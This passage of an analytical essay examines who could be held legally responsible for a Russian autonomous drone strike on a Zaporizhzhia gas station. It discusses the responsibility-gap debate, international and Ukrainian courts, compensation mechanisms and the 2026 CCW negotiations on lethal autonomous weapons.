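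The ICC tries only individuals, so it cannot try Nvidia. An executive could be liable only if they helped for the purpose of facilitating the crime, and nothing suggests that anyone at Nvidia did. Selling a general-purpose computer to a student is too remote from an attack on a gas station to make the seller responsible for it.

Resellers who know where the goods are going are more plausible defendants, usually for breaking export controls. The prosecutor would have to prove that they knew or should have known the buyer was in Russia, but would not need to prove anything about the gas station. US officials told Reuters that China and Hong Kong remain major transit points for restricted technology, and Ukraine estimates that about 60% of the foreign parts in Russian weapons arrive through China, The Insider reports.

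Another case in Anthropic's report shows how such trade can work. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong and to write enquiries that disguised the final customer. The goods included German-made magnetometers, but Anthropic does not mention Nvidia modules. His briefings to his director said the aim was to get round European trade controls. They would be strong evidence in a sanctions case because they record what the buyer knew, but a distributor who answered one of the disguised enquiries might not have known who the goods were for.

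Victims can also sue for negligence, which requires neither purpose nor knowledge. In December 2025, Ukrainians harmed in earlier attacks sued Intel, AMD and Texas Instruments in Texas, alleging that the companies had failed to keep their chips out of Russian weapons. The families of the three dead could try a similar suit against Nvidia. They would have to show that reasonable checks would have kept this module out of the drone, which is hard to prove for a second-hand module, and that the lack of those checks caused the deaths. Causation would also be hard to prove, since a Molniya with a different computer might have hit the same wall.

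### Russia

In theory, the simplest claim is against Russia as a state. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and, if the case demands, liable to pay compensation for violations. Ukraine would have to prove that Russian forces launched the drone and that the attack broke the laws of war, but would not have to identify the crew or prove anyone's intent.

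Russia could not avoid responsibility by saying that software had picked the tank, or by blaming freelance developers, whoever paid them. Its responsibility would rest on its own forces' use of the drone.

Damages also depend on whether the deaths resulted from the violation, and they seem to have. If the operators had no right to attack the station, the drone should not have been over that neighbourhood, and a crash into a building is a foreseeable result of flying it there. A civil court could award compensation on that reasoning even though a criminal court could not convict anyone of murder.

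### Is there a responsibility gap?

A responsibility gap is said to exist when a machine causes a wrong for which no person can fairly be held responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in *The Responsibility Gap* in 2004. He argued that people are normally responsible for a machine because they know how it will behave and can control it. But a machine that keeps learning can change its own rules while it operates, so its makers and users may be unable to predict what it does, and it seems unfair to blame them for it.

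Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons. He imagines an aircraft run by a sophisticated AI that bombs surrendering soldiers, for reasons of its own and with full knowledge of what it is doing. The programmers could not have predicted this choice. The commanding officer ordered the mission, but the orders did not determine what the machine did. Nobody can punish the machine, because punishment requires something that can suffer. Sparrow compares this to using child soldiers, who make decisions that their commanders do not fully control but are not responsible for those decisions. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can answer for each death.

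*Mind the Gap* (2015), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic, makes the legal version of the argument. It accepts that a person who deliberately uses an autonomous weapon to commit a crime would be guilty. But it argues that command responsibility would not cover an unforeseen attack, because Article 28 requires a subordinate who has committed a crime, and a machine cannot commit one. It also argues that the immunity of governments and their contractors would obstruct civil claims.

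These arguments mostly don't apply to the choice of the gas station, because people made it. The crew are the human subordinates that Article 28 requires. Matthias's argument starts from machines that learn in operation, and the Molniya's detector probably did not learn in flight. Sparrow, the philosopher best known for applying the responsibility gap to weapons, doubts that the drone was fully autonomous, since people had chosen so much of the attack. "There's not an enormous amount of choice going on there", he says in Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), an interview from September. His 2007 article treats weapons with this little independence like long-range artillery, whose shells may land off target. The officer who gives the order accepts that risk and remains responsible. By Sparrow's reasoning, then, this strike leaves no responsibility gap.

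Another passage in Sparrow's 2007 article fits the deaths better. He objects to anti-personnel mines partly because nobody takes responsibility for deciding who gets killed, so it is "mere accident" which civilians die. Nobody decided that a student and two men near a wall would die on 6 July. But nobody decided on the deaths of many people killed by stray shells either, long before drones had object detectors, so this is a good objection to careless attacks in general.

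Those who deny that there is a gap usually point to the people who program or command the weapon. Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the laws of war, wrote in 2013 that a person who programs a weapon to commit war crimes is accountable for them, as is a commander who knew or should have known and did nothing. Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, thinks the gap comes partly from imagining these weapons as agents when they are tools. He expects accountability for munitions, which include the Molniya, to be the same or nearly the same as for existing weapons.

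Horowitz admits that it may be unfair to punish a commander for a malfunction that was not his fault, though the threat of punishment would encourage commanders to use only weapons they trust. He also notes that accidents with ordinary weapons often go unpunished. Nobody was held personally accountable after an American Patriot battery shot down allied aircraft in 2003. He asks whether autonomous weapons should have to meet a higher standard. Perhaps they should if armies will use them much more often, but deaths for which nobody is held responsible are not unique to machines that choose targets.

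Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, objects to treating the problem as a legal one. She writes that scholars have not resolved the gap in a way that takes wider ideas of moral responsibility seriously, and that "not all that is lawful is necessarily ethical". She sees responsibility as a relation between people, in which those who use force must answer to those it affects. Sparrow similarly argues that relatives are entitled to know who is responsible for a death and what their reasons were. By this standard, the families are owed an explanation, which a conviction or a payment would not necessarily give them. None of the accounts of the strike includes one from the people who ordered it.

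### If the station had been supplying the army

If the station had been fuelling a Ukrainian brigade, the operators would have been entitled to attack it, so the charge of directing an attack at a civilian object would no longer apply. Any remaining charge would depend on how the attack went wrong.

Because the drone hit the wall, the three deaths would be accidental harm from an otherwise lawful attack. A prosecutor could allege that the harm was clearly excessive, but would have to prove that the accused knew in advance that it would be. The Rome Statute does not make it a crime to take too few precautions. The planner who sent a barely tested drone past an apartment building might therefore not be guilty of any crime at the ICC, even if he had broken Article 57 of the protocol. The same would be true of a planner whose piloted drone lost its radio link and hit the same wall, so letting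 the machine choose a target did not create this gap in liability.

If the drone had got past the building and dived at a family's van, the software's choice would matter a great deal, because the operators would have meant to hit a tank. In the earlier example with invented figures, about 12% of the objects the detector labelled as tanks were visitors' cars. An officer who knew that figure and launched anyway would have taken a serious risk with civilian lives, but he would not have intended to hit the van, and 12% is far below virtual certainty.

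Marta Bo, an expert in international criminal law, examined this problem in a 2021 article on autonomous weapons and the war crime of attacking civilians. The outcome depends on the state of mind the crime requires. If knowingly taking the risk is enough, as it was for Galić, a court could convict the officer. If he must have meant to attack civilians or been virtually certain that he would, he goes free, which leaves a gap in responsibility.

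The situation is worst if nobody measured the error rate. An officer who has never seen a figure is harder to convict of recklessness than one who has, so under a strict rule about what people knew, armies benefit from not testing. Article 28's "should have known" standard would not help, because the crew would have committed no crime for the commander to prevent. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition is meant to rule out this situation.

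Holding states responsible would fill part of the gap. The lawyer Rebecca Crootof argued in *War Torts* (2016) that autonomous weapons could cause serious violations that no person intended or recklessly risked, and that states should have to pay for them. A tort is a civil wrong, remedied by compensation rather than prison. Her proposal suits the attack on the van because it would give the family a claim without anyone having to find a guilty officer. It would also give states a financial reason to test their weapons. Critics can reply that a government may treat compensation as a routine expense, and that a payment does not express the condemnation that a conviction does.

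A system that held states responsible only for violations would not cover every case. The laws of war accept that some civilians will die in lawful attacks. If the drone hit the wall on its way to a lawful target and the planners had taken every feasible precaution, Russia would not have broken those laws and would owe nothing under such a system.

### Evidence

Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that when a drone flies without a link, it becomes impossible to verify what it saw or targeted, even afterwards. This practical point is stronger than his point about intent. Without that proof, guilty people could go free even where the law is clear.

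The terrain images and target classes that Ukrainian officials say they read reflect human decisions, and a prosecutor would need them to show that people sent the drone to attack a gas station. There is no known record of the software's own choice in the last seconds. A prosecutor would hardly need one if the charge were attacking a civilian site, but it could decide the case if the intended site was a lawful target.

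A court would want the module itself, a record of who had handled it, and an expert whom the defence could question. It would also want to know which drone the module came from.

### Courts and claims

Ukrainian courts are the most likely place for a trial. Article 438 of Ukraine's criminal code punishes violations of the laws of war, with up to life imprisonment if they involve murder. Since 2024 the code has also provided for command responsibility. Ukraine can try suspects in absentia and has convicted many Russian soldiers this way. Such a verdict establishes facts and identifies a culprit, but he serves no sentence unless Russia hands him over or Ukraine captures him. Judges would also have to take the Russian side's military justification seriously, because soldiers have immunity for lawful acts of war.

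The ICC also has jurisdiction. Ukraine became a member on 1 January 2025, and the court can try anyone for war crimes committed on a member's territory, including citizens of Russia, which is not a member. When it joined, Ukraine declared that for seven years it would not accept the court's jurisdiction over war crimes by its own nationals. The declaration does not protect Russians, but it means the court probably could not examine Ukraine's strikes on gas stations in Belgorod, which took place on a non-member's territory.

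The closest precedent is the International Criminal Court's warrants for attacks on Ukraine's power grid. In March 2024 the court issued warrants for Sergei Kobylash, who commanded Russia's long-range aviation, and Viktor Sokolov, who commanded the Black Sea Fleet. In June it added the former defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, and the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov. The charges include directing attacks at civilian objects and causing excessive harm to civilians. The judges thought that even if some of the power stations were military objectives, the expected civilian harm was clearly excessive.

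The first charge would also apply to a campaign against civilian gas stations. The second would be harder to use, since cutting off electricity to millions of people in winter does more harm than closing a filling station. The court concentrates on senior suspects and large patterns of attacks, so the strike of 6 July would more likely be one incident among hundreds than a separate case. Someone would still have to arrest the accused, because the ICC does not hold trials in their absence.

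Fewer courts can hear claims against Russia itself. The European Court of Human Rights cannot hear complaints against Russia about events after September 2022, when Russia ceased to be bound by the European Convention on Human Rights. The International Court of Justice can hear a case against a state only if that state consents, and Russia has not given general consent to cases about violations of the laws of war.

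The families can file claims with the Register of Damage for Ukraine, which the Council of Europe set up in 2023. It records claims for harm that Russia has caused in Ukraine since February 2022, including the death of a close relative, regardless of what kind of weapon was involved or who was steering it. The register cannot award money. An international claims commission would decide how much each family is owed, under a convention that states began signing in December 2025 and that needs 25 ratifications to take effect. The commission would have no power to take the money from Russia.

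## Would the rules under negotiation have forbidden the strike?

The text that governments negotiated in 2026 would probably have forbidden the strike only if the gas station was civilian, and the laws of war already forbid attacks on civilian objects. If the station was supplying the army, the text would probably have let the operators send a drone that chose which tank at the station to hit. One proposed rule, limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, would have forbidden the strike in either case, but the draft no longer contained it by the final session.

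The text is part of the report that the CCW expert group adopted on 4 September (document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3). EJIL: Talk! quotes it as containing "a set of elements of an instrument", which means material for possible rules, and it is not binding. Hours before the adoption, Türkiye said the elements create no new legal obligations, according to a United Nations transcript. The question is therefore whether the elements would forbid a strike like this one if states made them binding as they stand.

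### The prohibitions

The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS prohibited making civilian objects "the object of an attack" by a lethal autonomous weapon, repeating Article 52 of Additional Protocol I. The clause presumably survived later negotiations, since it is not among the cuts described in Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) or the Korean news magazine Hankyoreh 21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026). It would cover an attack on an ordinary city station even though the drone never got there.

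The same draft prohibited autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, and Human Rights Watch confirms that the final report restricts such systems. This rule would probably not cover the Molniya, because an army could lawfully use one against fuel tanks at an isolated military depot.

Until the last week, the draft had a clause more useful for this case, which prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require. A crew flying a drone to discover its mistakes could hardly anticipate where it would explode. The Russians could argue that the small charge limited the effects, but it limited only the size of the explosion, and the problem on 6 July was the location.

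Hankyoreh 21 reports that delegations disagreed over this clause. Israel said the laws of war require a reasonable effort to assess expected harm from the information available before an attack, but do not require anyone to foresee the weapon's effects. The United States said the clause duplicated another one, which allows these weapons to be used only in accordance with international law. Austria replied that the clause had long been in the text without objection and fully reflected existing law.

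The Israeli and American objections are hard to reconcile, because Israel said the clause went beyond existing law and the United States said it merely repeated that law. If the United States was right, Russia has the same duties without the clause, though they are harder to cite. If the clause did go further, as Israel said, the group gave up a new protection that would have applied to flights like this one.

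The group also cut a requirement that states be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain what their weapons do. Russia, India and Israel had objected that terms such as "traceability" were unclear. Türkiye's delegation called absolute predictability unrealistic for systems that learn, and Pakistan's replied that nobody was asking for absolute predictability. In the chair's summary, the remaining requirement is that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances "can be understood". The chair had explained on 3 September that actual understanding "is difficult to ensure", according to a United Nations transcript. A drone under test could easily meet this requirement, because its effects can be understood eventually, after enough crashes.

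Another deleted clause would have required states to review any change to an existing weapon that affected how it identifies, selects and engages targets. Loading an object detector onto a Molniya is such a change. Additional Protocol I arguably already requires Russia to review it, but the clause would have made that duty explicit.

### Control and human judgement

The June draft made "human judgement and control" necessary for lawful use. The final report has "control and human judgment" instead, and delegations argued hard over the word order. Israel's delegate said people could easily read the old phrase as meaning ongoing human control over the weapon, according to the United Nations transcript. Portugal worried that "control" on its own might not have to be human. The British delegate answered that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that keep an attack lawful.

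In 2025, Pakistan had offered definitions that help to apply the phrase. It defined human judgement as deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and whether the attackers have taken feasible precautions. It defined human control as the ability to act on those decisions by starting an attack, stopping it, or changing its method or target. The Molniya's operators could make all the judgements before launch. They could also start the attack and set its conditions, but they could not stop or change it.

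Programming the destination and loading the target class would probably have been enough human control under the September text. The version delegates discussed in the last week let people exercise control "directly or indirectly", and Canada's delegate understood this to include steps taken before an attack. Russia could say that its crew exercised indirect control in this way.

One phrase under discussion that week would have changed the result. According to the United Nations transcript, it would have required people to keep the ability to act on their judgement for as long as the weapon was operating. Nobody could do that once the Molniya was in the air. Singapore's delegate objected that the phrase seemed to demand constant human control, which is impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. That objection is sound for air defence, but it is weak for a drone that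 flies for nine minutes towards a stationary tank. A narrower rule could require the ability to intervene whenever there is time.

The limits on how an army may use these weapons would not have forbidden the flight either. By 2023 the group had agreed that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. The later drafts kept this idea but, as the ICRC's delegate pointed out, set no maximum area or time. Bangladesh's delegate feared that wording such as "can limit" would make safeguards optional, and Canada's did not regard the measures as obligations that must all be met together.

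Numerical limits would have done little to prevent the strike. The Molniya's short flight to a single station would easily have met a 30-minute cap on flight time and a one-square-kilometre cap on search area. It would also have met the limit on the number of engagements, which the group dropped, because the drone could attack only once. Such limits restrain weapons that roam, like the Harpy, much more than weapons that fly straight to a place full of people.

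The December draft also called for weapons that people can deactivate in time "and/or" that can destroy or neutralise themselves. Because of the "and/or", a state could comply with a weapon that destroys itself but that people cannot deactivate. Over a city, such a weapon could be worse than one with neither feature.

### What the ICRC proposed

The position the ICRC adopted in 2021 would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, ban those used against people, and regulate the rest. The ban on unpredictable weapons covers those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would probably have covered the Molniya if the flight was a test, for the same reason as the clause on anticipated effects.

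The proposed ban on anti-personnel weapons would not have forbidden the strike, even though it killed three people. The wording proposed in the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) covers weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or with a target profile that represents people. The Molniya's target profile was probably a propane tank. The people sheltering by the wall did not trigger it, and as far as anyone knows, its software was not set to detect people.

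The ICRC still has good reasons for wanting this ban. It expects that police and other security forces would use such weapons if armies developed them, and that armed groups and criminals would get hold of them. Its *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (3 December 2026) argues that states urgently need to revisit a specific prohibition. The ban would apply to the Ukrainian test near Bakhmut, where the drones were to kill whatever they found, and to a Molniya whose detector someone had retrained on pedestrians. But campaigners are wrong to cite the three deaths in Zaporizhzhia as a reason for it.

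The case is a much better argument for the ICRC's other addition, that "the use of LAWS is restricted to military objectives by nature". Tanks, warships and military radars qualify. A city gas station doesn't, even while it is fuelling army trucks, because its military role comes from its use. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then goes back to carrying civilians before the weapon strikes. A gas station can change in the same way between one delivery and the next, and no drone camera would detect the change.

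According to the working paper, earlier drafts, including the one from December 2025, would have confined the weapons to "military objects". The first version of the final report, which the chair circulated on 7 July, the day after the strike, no longer contained this restriction.

The restriction would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking some lawful targets, such as an ordinary warehouse where an army stores shells. A piloted drone or a missile could still attack the warehouse, so the military disadvantage is smaller than it looks. Critics can fairly reply that the missile might kill more people than the autonomous drone would have. The restriction would also bind Ukraine if it wanted to send autonomous drones against gas stations in Belgorod.

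The ICRC's 2021 position also recommends limiting where armies use these weapons, for example to places where no civilians are present. That limit would have ruled out the flight over Zaporizhzhia, whatever the station was doing.

| Rule | Fate | Forbids the strike if the station was civilian? | If it supplied the army? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks on civilian objects | Presumably kept in the September report | Yes | No |
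| No weapons incapable of lawful use | Kept | Probably not | Probably not |
| No use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Cut in September | Yes, if the flight was a test | Yes, if the flight was a test |
| Control and human judgement | Kept, apparently including indirect control | Only if nobody properly checked the station | Probably not |
| Limits on target types, duration and area | Apparently kept, without numbers | No | No |
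| Military objectives by nature only | Gone by July | **Yes** | **Yes** |
| No weapons triggered by people | Not included | No | No |
| Only where no civilians are present | ICRC recommendation | **Yes** | **Yes** |

### What governments decided in November

The report went to the CCW's review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November. The conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument, according to the legal news service Jurist. It did not agree to negotiate a treaty, and states will decide only after the drafting whether the result is a binding protocol or a framework without legal force.

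The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing laws of war already govern these weapons. In March, both had already opposed new binding instruments on the grounds that existing law was sufficient, according to a Reuters story carried by Al-Monitor (2026).

Russia's delegate explained his country's view more fully at a preparatory meeting in September. He said Russia saw no convincing arguments for "any preventive additional restrictions or prohibitions", according to the United Nations transcript, and thought autonomous weapons could reduce harm. He called human control an important element in complying with the laws of war, but said states should decide its forms and methods for themselves.

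By that standard, programming a drone and then losing all contact with it could count as human control. But Russia says existing law is enough, so it also accepts that this law applies, and the strike on the gas station was probably illegal under it. The argument would be more persuasive if Russia had published an investigation of the three deaths.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama together led the push for a binding protocol. Austria's delegate had warned in September that another mandate only for discussion would settle nothing. Support has grown quickly. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that in September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 parties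 to the CCW, a majority of its members. In November the campaign Stop Killer Robots gave a higher count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, although Jurist describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

Ukraine's position is harder to establish. Jurist lists it neither among the leaders of the push for a treaty nor among the opponents. Ukraine has partially banned autonomous targeting but has also run its own trials in Crimea. It is short of soldiers and faces constant jamming, so it has obvious reasons to keep autonomous targeting as an option. But it also has more civilians exposed to such drones than any state in the treaty bloc.

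Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, and his foreign ministry called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The new mandate goes further than the old one, which asked only for elements of an instrument. But the instrument will need Russia's consent, so a clause that would have forbidden this strike is unlikely to survive unless Russia sees some advantage in it. The states that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did for landmines in 1997. They would probably get stricter rules that way, but without Russia or the United States.

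### An attack nobody observes

Castellanos-Jankiewicz finds another weakness in the September report, whose language covers human control before and during deployment. He argues that once a drone loses contact, only what people did before launch still matters for liability, and those people may never have seen the actual target. Operators could therefore escape responsibility for what happens in the unobserved part of the flight.

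He describes drones that lose their link to jamming, but the Molniya had no link. That makes it easier to write a rule for, because the people who built and launched it chose to send it without one. He also overstates the gap for this strike. The destination and the target class were both set before launch, and they are enough to show a violation if the station was civilian. The gap exists when the site is a lawful target and something goes wrong on the way or at the end. Then the duties before launch may all have been met, at least formally, and nobody can find out what happened.

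One remedy is a duty to record data. A delegate from the University of Nottingham offered the group a definition of traceability as recording, preserving and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour, Hankyoreh 21 reports. Storage is no obstacle. With invented figures, a drone that kept ten pictures a second for its last minute, at 0.2 megabytes each, would need:

10 × 60 × 0.2 = 120 megabytes

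A cheap memory card holds far more than that. It is harder to make the card survive the explosion, and to persuade an army to equip its drones with a record that the enemy will recover from the wreckage. Encryption would protect the record, but then only the state that launched the drone could read it. A log kept on the ground would be more practical, and could show who approved the flight, what pictures of the station they had, and how old those pictures were. Neither record would have saved anyone on 6 July, but the families might have learned from either one why the strike happened.

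An automatic abort acts earlier, but one that reacts only to people near the target would not have helped on 6 July. A fuse that armed the charge only after the software had found a tank and begun its final approach might have. A drone that hit an apartment building on the way would then not explode, though it could still hurt someone and would leave an unexploded charge in the street. This fuse would also have failed on 6 July if the software had already turned towards a tank behind the building.

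The remaining option is to ban attacks in populated areas by autonomous weapons that no person can watch and stop. Protocol III of the CCW, which binds both Russia and Ukraine, already prohibits attacks with air-delivered incendiary weapons on military objectives within a concentration of civilians. A similar rule for unobserved autonomous weapons would have forbidden the flight over Zaporizhzhia without anyone having to establish who bought fuel at the station. The rule would need an exception for air defence, or it would outlaw some of the systems that protect cities.

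This ban comes closest to closing the gap, because it rules out unobserved attacks instead of relying on reconstructing them afterwards. A duty to record would still be useful outside cities. But Russia could have complied with the ban by switching off the object detector and sending the same drone to fixed coordinates, and it might still have hit the same wall. To prevent deaths like these, the rule would have to cover every drone that flies into a city with nobody able to stop it, whether or not the drone chooses its target. Governments with large stocks of missiles would soon ask why the rule covered only drones.

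Castellanos-Jankiewicz also wants liability for the companies that build these weapons, and criticises the report for giving them no responsibilities. Such duties would naturally have gone in the references to design and development, which the final version removed, according to Human Rights Watch.

### A state that already breaks the rules

An obvious objection is that Russia seems unlikely to obey a new rule, especially in a treaty it may never join. It has been bound by Additional Protocol I for decades and probably violated it by attacking the station. Worse, a treaty that only careful states respect could leave Ukraine with fewer weapons than Russia.

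Supporters of a treaty often reply that a ban creates a stigma that affects even states outside it. The record on landmines is mixed, and stigma seems to work best on governments that do not expect to be invaded. Most countries, including many that had used landmines, gave them up after a 1997 treaty banned them. Russia never joined the treaty and has mined large parts of Ukraine. In 2025, Ukraine and several of Russia's other neighbours moved to leave or suspend it.

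Still, Russia seems to see some value in appearing to comply with the law, since its Defence Ministry claimed that the gas stations it hit were refuelling army vehicles. That claim is a defence under Article 52, but would not be one under a rule that limited targets to military objectives by nature.

Export controls are a weaker reply. The clause on manufacture and transfer, which the chair removed in September, concerned finished weapons that cannot be used lawfully, whereas a Jetson Orin is a general-purpose computer. Western controls already cover sales to Russia, but the modules still get there. A treaty could do more about complete drones, because a state that had joined a ban would find it harder to sell them or let them pass through its ports. Armenia's delegate told the group that the transfer and possible diversion of such systems still needed attention, according to the United Nations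 transcript.

The best reply is that a violation of the new rule could be easier to prove. To show that the strike broke existing law, an investigator has to find out who was using the gas station in July and what a Russian officer believed about it. If the rule limited autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, the investigator would instead need the drone's destination and evidence that it was built to choose its own target. Much of that evidence may already exist if Ukrainian officials have described the drones' files correctly, and the investigator would not need a witness from inside the Russian army.

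Whether new rules would put Ukraine at a disadvantage also depends on which rule states adopt. A ban on all autonomous weapons would hurt a defender who is short of pilots, but a rule limiting them to targets that are military objectives by nature would still let Ukraine use autonomous drones against the tanks, guns, radars and launchers that Russia brings to the front.
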